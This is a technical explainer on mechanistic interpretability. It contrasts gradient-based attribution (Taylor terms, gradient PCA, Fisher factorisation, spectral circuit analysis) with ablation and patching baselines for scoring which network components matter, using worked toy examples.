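# Gradients and Ablations as Evidence of What a Neural Network's Components Do

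## Sensitivity and removal: two measures of what a component does

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers that control this arithmetic, called parameters, without an engineer choosing each one. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a trained network do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's practical aims, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their parameters, and predicting how they will act in untested situations.

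Most of this work eventually raises the narrower question of which parts of the network produce a behaviour. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal could depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on something superficial, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that uses the concept of toxicity is much more likely to behave well on new requests, but both kinds of model refuse this one, so telling them apart requires examining their internals.

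Researchers have two main ways to measure what a component does. They can compute derivatives, which give the rate at which the output would change if the component changed slightly. Or they can remove the component, run the network again and see how the output differs. The two measures often agree, but when they don't, it is not obvious which to believe.

### Components and metrics

A component is any part of a network that a researcher scores. It can be a neuron (one number computed inside the network), an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between positions in the text), a whole layer, a single weight, or a direction in the space of all weights. Neurons and heads are also units, which means that they produce an activation (the value they compute on a given input) and that a researcher can switch them off. Researchers choose these components partly for convenience.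 Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks do not naturally divide along architectural lines, because single neurons and heads tend to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron's score therefore reflects the whole mixture of things it responds to.

The metric, written M, is the single number whose change the researcher wants to explain. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and Nanda's metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A component that only favours names over other words raises both logits equally, so its effect cancels and the metric isolates the choice between the two names. If the metric were the probability of "Mary" alone, the same component would look important.

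### The two questions

Given a component and a metric, a researcher can ask how much M would change if the component were nudged, or how much M does change if the component is removed or replaced. These sound like a weak and a strong version of one question, and they are not. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show why with a savings model. Capital after ten years is

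C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. An extra dollar in the second investment yields almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. Now suppose the saver had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, and 105,000 of it comes from the first. So the second investment wins on the nudge and the first wins on removal, by a wide margin in both cases, with no error anywhere.

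Ancona and colleagues call the nudge "local" and the removal "global". They write about a network's inputs, but the arithmetic is the same for its internal components. The local measure suits someone who wants to change the output with the smallest possible adjustment, such as an attacker who alters an image imperceptibly to make a classifier fail. The global measure is better suited to finding out what a component's presence contributed. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that the local measure explains a variation of the function but not the function's value. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) concludes that local and global explanations should each be compared only with others of the same kind.

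For removal, Mueller and colleagues borrow a formula from the statistics of causation, the indirect effect:

IE = M(v) − M(do(v′))

Here v is the component's value in a normal run, and "do" means that the experimenter forces the component to the value v′ while the rest of the network computes as usual. This intervention is called an ablation, and v′ is the baseline. The baseline can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the component's value on some other input. Mueller and colleagues stress that the choice of baseline strongly affects which components appear important.

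In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* used both measures to trim unneeded units from small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training set for each unit, which was too much computation for them, so they estimated it. They imagined multiplying the unit's output by a coefficient α, which is 1 when the unit works normally and 0 when it is removed. Then they took the slope of the error at α = 1 and assumed that it stays the same all the way down to 0. Most of the problems with using gradients as evidence about removal come from this assumption.

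In their first test it did little harm. They trained networks with four inputs, A to D, where attending to A alone was enough to solve the task. Removing A raised the error by 5.36 on average, and the slope gave 0.46. Both measures put the other three inputs close to zero. The shortcut found the right input and missed the size of its effect by a factor of more than ten. (The likely reason is that a trained network's squashing function is nearly flat around its final answers, so the slope there is shallow.)

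The choice of metric had a larger effect. In a second task, one hidden unit handled a rule covering fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. With absolute error as the metric, the slope was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, which is almost flat once the answers are nearly right, the slopes were 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit above the rule unit.

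### Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

Three objects from calculus describe exactly how nudging components relates to removing them. Let a = (a₁, …, aₙ) be the values of the components under study, and let M(a) be the metric when the components have those values.

The gradient ∇M(a) is the list of slopes (∂M/∂a₁, …, ∂M/∂aₙ). Each entry is the rate at which M changes when one component changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed.

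The Jacobian extends the gradient to functions with several outputs. It is a table with one row per output and one column per component, and the entry in row i and column j is ∂fᵢ/∂aⱼ. A gradient is a Jacobian with a single row. Jacobians can also describe how changes at one point inside a network affect another. *SCAN* (2026), a method for editing what a language model knows, uses one to approximate the effect that a vector written by one layer has at another.

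The Hessian H holds the second derivatives, ∂²M/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ, which describe how the slopes change. Its diagonal entries give the curvature along each component. Each off-diagonal entry gives the rate at which the slope for one component changes as another component changes, so these entries show which pairs of components act together. With n components, the Hessian has n² entries, which is too many to write down for a model with billions of weights.

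### What a first-order method leaves out

Now change the components by d, where d is the replacement values minus the current values. Taylor's theorem splits the resulting change in the metric into pieces:

M(a + d) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·d + ½ dᵀHd + R

The first term on the right is slope times distance, summed over the components. The second corrects for curvature and for interactions between pairs of components, and the remainder R contains all higher-order terms. An ablation measures the entire left side, which is the indirect effect with the sign reversed. A first-order method computes only ∇M(a)·d. Attribution patching, which Nanda's article introduces, computes this product with d taken from a second input.

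If the function is smooth, the omitted part shrinks with the square of the step, so halving d cuts the second term to a quarter. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives a bound of this type for a language model, where ablating an attention head changes the input to the processing layer after it. The error in its first-order formula is at most a constant times the squared size of that change, where the constant bounds the curvature between the original and changed inputs. The error is therefore small for small changes, but removal is usually not a small change, since it takes a component from its full value to the baseline in one step.

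The first-order score and the ablation must use the same d, which is easy to get wrong. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) tested this on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision with 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to ablate each class in turn. Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with an average taken from other stimuli and compared the measured effects with first-order scores. When the scores assumed the same replacement, their ranking correlated with the measured one at 0.872, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation. When they assumed replacement by zero, the correlation fell to 0.126. Repeated runs of the same ablation correlated at 0.98 or better, so noise doesn't explain the drop. The mismatched scores still separated the connections that mattered from the rest almost as well as the matched ones (0.933 against 0.970, where 0.5 is chance), so someone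 who only wanted a shortlist could easily have missed the mistake.

Training pushes a network towards a minimum of its error, where the slope of the error with respect to every parameter is zero. The first term of the Taylor series vanishes there, so a first-order estimate based on the training error would score every parameter as irrelevant. Le Cun, Denker and Solla faced this problem in *Optimal Brain Damage*, when they wanted to delete weights from a network that read handwritten digits. They defined a parameter's saliency as the change in error that deleting it causes. Deleting each parameter and measuring the change was too laborious, so they estimated it from the second term of the series. They kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, because even their network of about 2,600 parameters had a Hessian of 6.5 million entries. The saliency of a parameter with value u and curvature h is then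 hu²/2.

The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the parameters. After that, the two diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attribute the gap to the off-diagonal terms they had discarded, which matter more as more parameters are deleted at once, and to higher-order terms, whose effect grows when the deleted parameters are large.

### Two small functions

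If a metric is M = 3a + 2b, with a = 4 and b = 1, then M = 14. The gradient is (3, 2) everywhere and the Hessian is zero. Removing a by setting it to zero makes d equal to −4 for a and 0 for b, so slope times distance gives −12. Recomputing the function gives M = 2, which is also a change of −12. Removing b gives −2 by both measures, and removing both components gives −14. Because M is linear, the two measures agree for every component, combination and baseline. However, the slope of 3 is not itself the effect of removing a, and a researcher who ranks components by slope alone ignores how far removal moves each one.

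Ancona and colleagues prove that this kind of agreement holds for every possible set of removed inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Real networks occasionally do. For example, all the methods they compared gave equivalent results on a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In that network, each word contributed to the classification more or less regardless of the words around it.

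Now take M = ab, at a = b = 0:

∂M/∂a = b = 0 and ∂M/∂b = a = 0

M(1, 1) − M(0, 0) = 1

Both slopes are zero, yet switching both components on changes the metric by 1. This change comes from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which equal 1 and make ½ dᵀHd exactly 1. Changing one component at a time also misses the effect, because switching on a or b alone leaves M at 0.

The two measures can differ for a single component only if the function is nonlinear between the component's current value and its baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the standard example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part, the gradient is zero, but returning the input to its baseline changes the output by 1.

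Removal and slope are still closer relatives than this makes them look. For one component set to zero, Ancona and colleagues write the effect of removal as

M(a) − M(0) = a × (average slope of M between 0 and a)

with the other components held at their inputs' values. A gradient method reads the slope at one end of the path. An ablation gives the average over the whole path without computing a slope at any point on it.

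### What "gradient-free" means

Researchers often call ablation gradient-free because it measures a component's effect using only forward passes, which run the network from input to output. They do one normal run and one with the component replaced, then subtract one metric value from the other. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which uses the chain rule to carry derivatives from the metric back through the network. Ablation therefore works even with a metric that has no useful slope, such as whether the final answer is right or wrong.

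Ablation takes one forward pass per component, while a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note that a complete causal account of n components would need an intervention on every subset, or 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million for twenty components. They also warn that gradients, though fast to compute, may not identify the computations that are causally effective.

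A method can use ablation to measure importance and still rely on gradients in training. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into parts, defines a part's importance by how far one can ablate it without changing the output, but learns the importance scores by minimising a differentiable loss, using gradients at every step. Arora and colleagues likewise replace activations with values from another input and use gradient descent to learn which replacements preserve the behaviour. A paper can also describe a gradient measurement as removal. *SCAN* describes its scores as the effect of setting a component's activation to zero, but computes only the first-order Taylor term, a gradient measurement, to save time.

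## Parameter Jacobians and principal components of gradients

A gradient describes the network at one input and differs from input to input. To find which parts matter across a whole task, researchers therefore collect gradients over many inputs and look for directions that most of them share. They usually differentiate with respect to the parameters, which stay the same for every input, rather than the activations. They usually find the shared directions with principal component analysis (PCA) or the closely related singular value decomposition (SVD).

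Gradient PCA needs no ablations and finds real structure in networks. But its scores can contradict an ablation even when the network is linear, where slope times distance predicts the effect of every ablation exactly. This happens because gradient PCA uses the slopes but not the distance.

### From gradients to a score for each unit

Take N inputs and a network with D parameters, written as one long vector θ. Compute the gradient of the metric with respect to θ for each input, and stack the N gradients as the rows of a matrix G. The SVD then factors this matrix as

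G = UΣVᵀ

The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular unit vectors in parameter space. The first is the direction along which the gradients have the largest total squared length, and each later column is the direction with the largest total among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The total along vⱼ is σⱼ², where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values on the diagonal of Σ. Researchers call the fraction σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) that direction's share of the energy or, when the gradients average to zero, of the variance.

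PCA does the same after subtracting the average gradient from every row. If all the inputs have nearly the same gradient, the SVD's first component is roughly that common gradient, whereas PCA removes it and keeps only the small differences.

Every direction has one entry per parameter, and every parameter belongs to some unit, such as an attention head. The squared entries of a direction add up to 1. A unit's score can therefore be its part of that sum, taken over the r leading directions:

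score(u) = Σⱼ Σₚ vⱼₚ², for directions j = 1 to r and parameters p in unit u

Some variants weight each direction by its energy, or divide by the number of parameters in the unit so that large units don't rank higher just because of their size.

Standard PCA uses a D × D matrix, which for GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters would have about 15 quadrillion entries. Researchers avoid building it by computing GGᵀ, which is only N × N and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. They then recover each direction with vⱼ = Gᵀuⱼ/σⱼ. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) uses this shortcut on windows of 10 to 30 vectors, for networks with one million to ten billion parameters. Because GGᵀ is N × N, N gradients can yield at most N directions.

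### Gradients of outputs and gradients of the loss

The result depends on what the researcher differentiates. The parameter Jacobian J(x) is the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, so it describes how every output would move. The chain rule ties it to the gradient of a training loss L:

∇L = Jᵀe

Here e is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. For half the squared error, e is the output minus the target. For cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, e is the predicted probabilities minus a vector that has 1 for the right word and 0 for all others.

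As the model fits an example better, e shrinks, and the loss gradient shrinks with it, even if J is large. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.99 on one example and 0.60 on another, and the two Jacobians are equally large. The second loss gradient is then 40 times as large as the first, and because PCA works with squares, the second example counts 1,600 times as much. PCA on raw loss gradients will therefore mostly reflect the examples that the model handles badly, which is a problem for a researcher who wants to explain a behaviour that the model performs well.

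One way around this is to differentiate a metric such as a logit difference, whose derivatives with respect to the two logits are always 1 and −1. Another is to scale every gradient to the same length, which works unless the gradient is exactly zero. A third is to measure how far the output is from something other than the correct answer.

### The Fisher matrix, the tangent kernel and K-FAC

A language model has tens of thousands of outputs, so its Jacobian has tens of thousands of rows for every input. The Fisher matrix condenses them into one object that covers the whole predicted distribution. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, define it for a single input x as

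F(x) = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

The average is over answers y drawn from the model's own predictions, so the definition doesn't depend on the correct answers. Changing the parameters by a small step δ moves the predicted distribution by about ½δᵀF(x)δ in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. There is no first-order term because the divergence is at its minimum when δ = 0.

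The Fisher matrix F(x) is Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the parameters and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The middle factor goes to zero as the model becomes certain of one answer, so the Fisher matrix also shrinks on confident predictions, right or wrong. Averaging F(x) over many inputs and taking the leading eigenvectors amounts to gradient PCA on the gradients for every possible answer, each weighted by the probability the model gives that answer.

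The neural tangent kernel uses the same derivatives to compare inputs. For a network with one output, the kernel entry for a pair of inputs is the inner product of their gradients, which measures how far a small training step on one input would move the output on the other. The kernel is therefore the matrix GGᵀ from the shortcut above. The SVD of G gives both the parameter directions, as its right singular vectors, and a way to group inputs by their kernel entries, through its left singular vectors.

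K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Fisher matrix in a form small enough to store. For one layer and one input vector, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is the outer product of the activations entering the layer and the gradient arriving at its output. K-FAC treats these two vectors as statistically independent and stores one covariance matrix for each. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs then needs two million numbers instead of a trillion. The factorisation also shows that weights applied to strongly varying activations get large Fisher values, regardless of what the weights are.

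### A sensitive weight that the network does not use

Consider a network with two inputs and two weights:

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0

The inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variance 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. The derivatives of f with respect to w₁ and w₂ are x₁ and x₂, so the gradient equals the input. The covariance matrix of the gradients therefore has 1 and 9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and PCA returns w₂ as the leading direction, with 9/10 of the variance.

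Ablating w₂ by setting it to zero doesn't change the output on any input, because w₂ is already zero. Ablating w₁ changes the output from 3x₁ to 0. Gradient PCA ranks w₂ above w₁, which is the wrong order for identifying what the network depends on.

PCA has made no error about sensitivity here. Adding 0.1 to w₂ changes the output by a mean square of 0.09, and adding 0.1 to w₁ changes it by only 0.01. Nor is curvature to blame, since f is linear in its weights. What PCA lacks is the distance. Removing a direction v of length 1 from the parameters replaces θ by θ − (θ·v)v, and to first order the metric changes by

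−(θ·v)(∇M·v)

PCA finds directions v along which the second factor is large across inputs. It doesn't use the first factor, θ·v, which is how far the current weights extend along v. In the example, θ·v is 0 for the leading direction. Multiplying each gradient by its weight corrects the ranking, giving 3x₁ for w₁ and 0 for w₂.

Training tends to produce such weights. If the right answer doesn't depend on x₂, any nonzero w₂ adds error in proportion to the variance of x₂, so the more x₂ varies, the more strongly training keeps w₂ at zero. Moving the weights in a steep direction would harm the network's performance, which is useful to know before editing or fine-tuning it. But the weights that lie along that direction may not contribute to that performance.

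### Rescaling a unit without changing the function

A ReLU unit passes on its input when that is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Let such a unit have an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, so that its contribution is f = v·ReLU(wx). Multiply w by a positive number k and divide v by k. Because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), the two changes cancel, and the network computes exactly the same function as before. (If the unit has a bias, it needs the factor k as well.)

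The rescaling does change the gradients. While the unit is on, the slope with respect to w is vx, which falls by a factor of k, and the slope with respect to v is wx, which rises by the same factor. With w = v = x = 1, both slopes are 1 and the squared length of the unit's gradient is 2. After rescaling with k = 10, the slopes are 0.1 and 10, and the squared length is 100.01. A large enough k can therefore put this unit at the top of a gradient PCA without changing the network's behaviour.

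Ablation has the same effect in both versions. Setting the unit's activation to zero changes f from 1 to 0 in each. Replacing the activation with its mean also changes f equally in both, because the mean is multiplied by k and the outgoing weight is divided by k. The product of a weight and its gradient is unchanged too. It is 1 for both w and v, before and after the rescaling.

Attention heads allow the same rescaling without a ReLU. A head computes values from the text with one matrix and maps the result to its output with another. Only linear operations act on the values in between, so multiplying one matrix by k and dividing the other by k leaves the output unchanged. Two networks that give the same output for every input can therefore have quite different leading gradient directions.

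### What perpendicular directions impose

Suppose that a network has two mechanisms, each used on half of the inputs, and that their gradients point 60 degrees apart. Neither SVD nor PCA recovers the direction of either gradient. The SVD must return perpendicular directions. Its first direction bisects the angle between the gradients and has 75% of the energy, and its second is the difference between them, with the other 25%. PCA subtracts the average gradient first, so it returns only the difference, with 100% of the remaining energy.

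If the mechanisms are perpendicular and equally common, they have equal energy. Any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span then fit the data equally well, so small random variations in the sample determine which pair PCA returns.

Ordering directions by energy favours mechanisms that are active often and have large gradients. A mechanism that is active on one input in a hundred, with gradients of typical length, holds about 1% of the energy. A researcher who keeps directions until they cover 95% may well discard it, although it could be the only mechanism that produces the right answer on those inputs. The method also squares the gradients, so it treats a gradient and its negative as the same direction and can't distinguish parameters that raise the metric from parameters that lower it.

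### Dropping the requirement

Matena and Raffel designed their method, NPEFF, for predictions with several causes. Earlier researchers had clustered gradients, which assigns each example to exactly one group. NPEFF instead approximates the Fisher matrix of each example i as a sum

F(xᵢ) ≈ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ, with every Wᵢⱼ ≥ 0

where hⱼ is a direction in parameter space and Wᵢⱼ is the strength of that direction in example i. The directions need not be perpendicular, and since the strengths cannot be negative, the terms can only add up and never cancel. Matena and Raffel scale every Fisher matrix to the same size, because otherwise a few atypical examples dominate the fit. The matrices are far too large to handle directly, so they project the gradients at random onto about 8,000 or 16,000 dimensions and afterwards reconstruct the directions in the full parameter space, on the assumption that each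 involves few parameters.

A later version of their paper tests the method on SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters. Human judges looked at the examples in which each direction was strongest. They saw a common theme for 78% of the directions on a topic-classification task and 90% on a trivia task, compared with 3% and 1% for random groups of examples. One direction stood for questions about losing weight quickly, and another for questions about the year someone died.

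Matena and Raffel also ran an ordinary SVD on gradients of the log-probability of the model's chosen answer. To compare the methods, they pushed the parameters along each direction and divided the resulting KL divergence on the direction's top examples by the divergence on random examples. A high ratio means the push selectively affected the top examples.

| Task | NPEFF on Fisher matrices | Same factorisation on single gradients | Gradient clustering | SVD on gradients |
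|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 16.5 | 16.9 | 3.79 | 5.55 |
| Question topic, 10 classes | 22.0 | 25.5 | 14.2 | 4.48 |
| User intent, 151 classes | 12.5 | 15.5 | 10.4 | 2.34 |
| Trivia | 45.1 | 51.1 | 33.0 | 3.95 |

The second and fourth columns of numbers start from the same gradients, so the difference between them comes from the factorisation. A factorisation that lets directions overlap but not cancel made the pushes between 3 and 13 times as selective as those from the SVD. The Fisher matrix itself gave no additional benefit on this test.

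Fisher matrices did help on the task with 151 classes. Matena and Raffel checked whether the top 16 examples of each direction all had the same predicted answer. This held for 87.1% of the directions from single gradients and 22.9% of those from Fisher matrices. They also looked for directions whose top examples shared a correct label but not a prediction, which suggests that the model detects a cue even when other cues outweigh it. These made up 20.5% of the directions from Fisher matrices, 1.8% of those from single gradients and 0.2% of those from the SVD. The gradient of one answer's probability mostly describes what favours that answer, and when there are many alternatives it misses much of what else happens in the model.

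Some of those outweighed cues were useful. The model classified 63.8% of the film reviews correctly with no worked examples in its prompt. Without using its answers, Matena and Raffel then built a simple classifier from the NPEFF directions, using the label shared by each direction's top examples. This classifier reached 88.7% accuracy, close to the model's own 91.6% with six worked examples. A classifier built the same way from SVD directions reached 65.3%.

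Matena and Raffel go too far in taking the selective pushes as evidence that the directions are causally important for the examples in question, as the unused weight shows. Adding a small amount to w₂ changes the output most where x₂ is large. At x₂ = 6 the squared change is four times the average, so the push is selective and would count as evidence that the weight is important, even though the network doesn't use it. Pushing along a direction tests sensitivity again, over a larger step, whereas showing that the network depends on the direction would require removing it.

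Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, dealt with the vanishing loss gradient differently, by differentiating the distance between the network's output on one input and its output on a second, randomly chosen input. This gradient is large wherever the parameters can move the first output towards or away from the second, no matter how well the network has learned its task. They considered measuring distance from the average output instead, but worried that averaging would destroy correlations between outputs.

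Their method, L3D, then learns a set of directions so that each gradient can be rebuilt from a few of them. It measures how much each direction contributes to each gradient in a batch, keeps the largest 10% of these contributions, reconstructs the gradients from those alone, and adjusts the directions to reduce the error. The directions may overlap. In practice, Chrisman and colleagues force them to have low rank, which limits their complexity and the computation needed to learn them.

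Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance, so they could check the results against those mechanisms, which is not possible in most interpretability work. In one network, ten inputs passed through a hidden layer of five neurons to ten outputs, and each output was a weighted sum of the inputs. Because there were half as many hidden neurons as inputs, the mechanisms had to share parameters and could not be perpendicular. L3D found ten directions, one per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The weights the researchers derived from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). On a deeper network trained to square each of its five inputs, L3D again found one direction per input, but the error rose to 32%. They attribute much of this error to having allowed too few directions per example.

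The evidence from real models is weaker. For one attention block of an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a hundred directions left 40% of the gradient unexplained. Many of the directions were still easy to interpret. The examples for one direction all ended in "Thank", where the next word is "you", and those for another ended in "Once upon". In a block of an image classifier, the unexplained share was lower, at 23%, but 40% of the directions were never active and many of the rest were harder to interpret.

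Pushing the small networks' parameters along a direction mainly changed the outputs associated with that direction. In the simplest network, a large enough push switched the corresponding computation off. But L3D is as likely to return a direction as its opposite, and it gives no natural step size, so the sign and size of the push that switches a computation off have to be found by trial. The missing information is again the factor θ·v. Changing the reference output doesn't supply it either. In the two-weight example with normally distributed inputs, gradients of the squared distance to another input's output still place 82% of their energy on the unused weight.

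Chrisman and colleagues' method relies on local gradients for attribution, and they call it "somewhat surprising" that these work as well as they do. They suspect this is because large models have many more parameters than they need, which leaves wide regions where the loss changes smoothly. If a future training method produced more compact networks, the gradient approximation might stop working.

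### Ranking attention heads by shared directions

Both of these methods look for directions without regard to the architecture. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to ranking heads. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), is the fullest recent example of scoring units through gradient SVD. SCA is meant to avoid a practical problem with activation patching, which needs pairs of prompts that match in everything except the feature under study. These pairs are laborious to write, and different pairs can lead to different heads. SCA needs only several wordings of the same prompt, although its usual metric, a logit difference, still requires a wrong answer to compare with the right one.

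For each task, Zhang and colleagues take 100 prompts in five wordings each and average the gradients over the five, so that effects of wording partly cancel. They then divide the network into blocks, one for the attention heads in each layer and one for its MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position in the text separately. Every block gets its own SVD, from which they keep as many directions as it takes to cover 95% of the energy. A unit's score is the product of two numbers:

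- the consistency of its block, which is the length of the average gradient after scaling each gradient to length 1, so that it is 1 if all gradients agree and near 0 if they cancel
- the unit's share of the kept directions, per parameter

That share weights all the kept directions equally, whether a direction has 60% of the energy or 2%. The singular values affect it only by determining where the cutoff falls.

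To evaluate the ranking, Zhang and colleagues replaced the activations of the top-ranked heads with values from a corrupted prompt and measured how quickly the metric fell. They compared SCA with edge attribution patching, which applies attribution patching to the connections between units, and with two refinements of it. On GPT-2 Small, SCA did about as well as all three methods on nine of twelve tasks. On the other three tasks, it needed 20 to 40 heads to produce the drop that the refined versions produced with 5 to 15. This is a good result, given that SCA ranks heads without using a corrupted prompt.

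The details are less flattering on the John-and-Mary task, known as indirect object identification, for which a published list of 26 heads exists. The paper's summary claims perfect precision for the ten highest-ranked heads, but its own repetition with three random seeds gives 0.93. Over the full ranking, SCA's average precision was 0.694, against 0.86 to 0.89 for edge attribution patching and about 0.18 for chance. SCA was best at finding the heads that write the final answer, and it tended to miss heads earlier in the process that detect repeated words. (The published list itself comes from patching experiments, which may favour the methods based on patching.)

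Zhang and colleagues argue that SCA captures collaborative computation that per-unit attribution discards. As evidence, they compare SCA with two simpler scores computed from the same gradients, the size of a unit's gradient and how consistently it points in one direction. Both scores did worse than SCA on all twelve tasks. Gradient size was close to a random ranking, and consistency often matched random or did worse. So comparing gradients across inputs extracts information that these two scores miss.

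Whether this something is collaboration is another matter. Compare two tiny networks:

f = w₁x + w₂x and f = w₁w₂x, both at w₁ = w₂ = 1

The gradient of both networks is (x, x) on every input, so any method that uses only these gradients gives the same answer for both. In the first network, removing either weight lowers the output by x and removing both lowers it by 2x, so the weights contribute separately. In the second, removing either weight lowers the output by x, which is all of it, so removing both has no further effect. Only the second network involves collaboration in any useful sense. A leading direction that spans several heads shows that their gradients rise and fall together across inputs, which can happen without the heads depending on one another. The experiments don't settle the matter either. Among the ten top-ranked heads, SCA did better than all three versions of edge attribution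 patching on four tasks, but the refined versions, which score each connection separately, did better than SCA on three others.

SCA also has the rescaling problem. It scores an attention head from the gradients of the head's value and output matrices. Multiplying one matrix by k and dividing the other by k would change the head's share without changing the network's behaviour, because the score doesn't use the size of the weights to compensate.

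The results on a second model, Pythia-160M, also suggest caution, because the gradients picked out heads whose directions made almost no difference when tested. Zhang and colleagues used their gradient directions to pick out heads that serve a single task, then projected the network's internal state onto those heads' directions and measured how much the right answer gained. In GPT-2 Small, using the heads picked for indirect object identification raised the logit difference on that task by 0.67 and did not raise it on any other task. In Pythia, using the heads picked for the same task changed the logit difference by less than 0.1, as did using those picked for a task about coloured objects. Zhang and colleagues describe the directions as "interpretive lenses rather than guaranteed mediators".

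### Principal components of training updates

Related work applies the SVD to parameter updates during training. Each row of the matrix is the difference between the parameters at one training step and the next, so it reflects both the loss gradients of a whole batch and how the training algorithm transforms them. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) finds that the updates in transformers of two sizes separate into a few coherent directions and a large remainder of noise. The boundary between these directions and the noise, which the paper calls the spectral edge, shifted within 200 steps of a change in the training data.

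In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) studied what the coherent directions do by training small transformers on arithmetic modulo 97. Some networks trained on this task first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to solve new ones, which is known as grokking. In all 12 runs with grokking, the gap between the second and third eigenvalues of the updates fell by a factor of 15 to 110. Only one of the 24 control runs showed a comparable fall.

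A score per head would have been useless here because each leading direction was spread almost evenly over the eight heads. Xu found that the most prominent block of attention weights held about 14% of a direction, against 12.5% for an even spread. The structure appeared only when he moved the parameters slightly along a direction and recorded which inputs were affected. For addition, the effect followed a wave across the possible sums, with up to 40% of the pattern's power at one frequency, compared with 2% at each frequency for an even spread. But directions below the edge showed some of the same pattern, averaging 18% against 29% for the leading three, and for subtraction the two groups did not differ.

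Updates are also a poor guide to what a finished network relies on. A weight that reached its proper value early in training changes little in later updates, even if removing it would change the output a lot.

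## Ablating and replacing units

Ablation directly tests what a trained network relies on, but it requires a value to replace the unit's own, and the choice of that value can change the unit's score severalfold.

### One ablation, step by step

To ablate a unit on one input, a researcher:

1. runs the network normally and records the metric M
2. runs it again on the same input and overwrites the unit's activation with the baseline
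3. lets everything downstream of the unit recompute from the new value
4. subtracts the first value of M from the second

The researcher then averages the result over many inputs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the overwriting a hard intervention. The paper describes a network as a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from the others, and a hard intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant. Later units can change a lot as a result, but earlier units keep their values because their inputs are unchanged.

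Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the current input and an average activation of 4 over many inputs, and it feeds directly into the metric M with a weight of 2. Setting the unit to zero changes M by 2 × (0 − 5) = −10. Setting it to its average changes M by 2 × (4 − 5) = −2. The first change is five times as large as the second, even though only the replacement value differs.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains the difference by splitting an activation into its average and its deviation on the current input, here 4 and 1. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A unit whose activation was 4 on every input would score −8 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation. The network might well fail without that unit, even though the unit's activation carries no information about the input.

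### Choosing the replacement

**Zero ablation** measures how the network performs when the unit's output is set to zero. Zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU neuron, which outputs it whenever it is off, but an attention head may never output exactly zero.

**Mean ablation** replaces a unit's value with its average over a set of inputs, to measure what the unit's variation across inputs contributes. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. In the John-and-Mary task, a unit that signals "a name comes next" has much the same value on every prompt. Replacing that value with the average over those prompts preserves the signal, so the ablation shows no effect, whereas using an average over ordinary text would remove it.

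**Resample ablation** replaces the unit's value with its value on another input chosen at random, so the replacement is always a value the unit actually takes. If the network is linear, the average change in M is the same as under mean ablation. But if the metric penalises changes in both directions, as squared error does, the average penalty is exactly twice that of mean ablation, because the replacement varies as much as the value it replaces.

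**Counterfactual ablation**, or activation patching, replaces a unit's value with its value on a matched second input, to measure whether the unit carries the information that differs between the two inputs. One standard task uses prompts such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", which the model should complete with a number above 12. In the second prompt, the starting year ends in 01, so any two digits would do. A unit that only signals that a year comes next has the same value in both runs, so it scores zero.

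**Optimal ablation** replaces a unit's activation with the constant that reduces the network's performance least. This measures how well the network could perform without the unit's information about the input.

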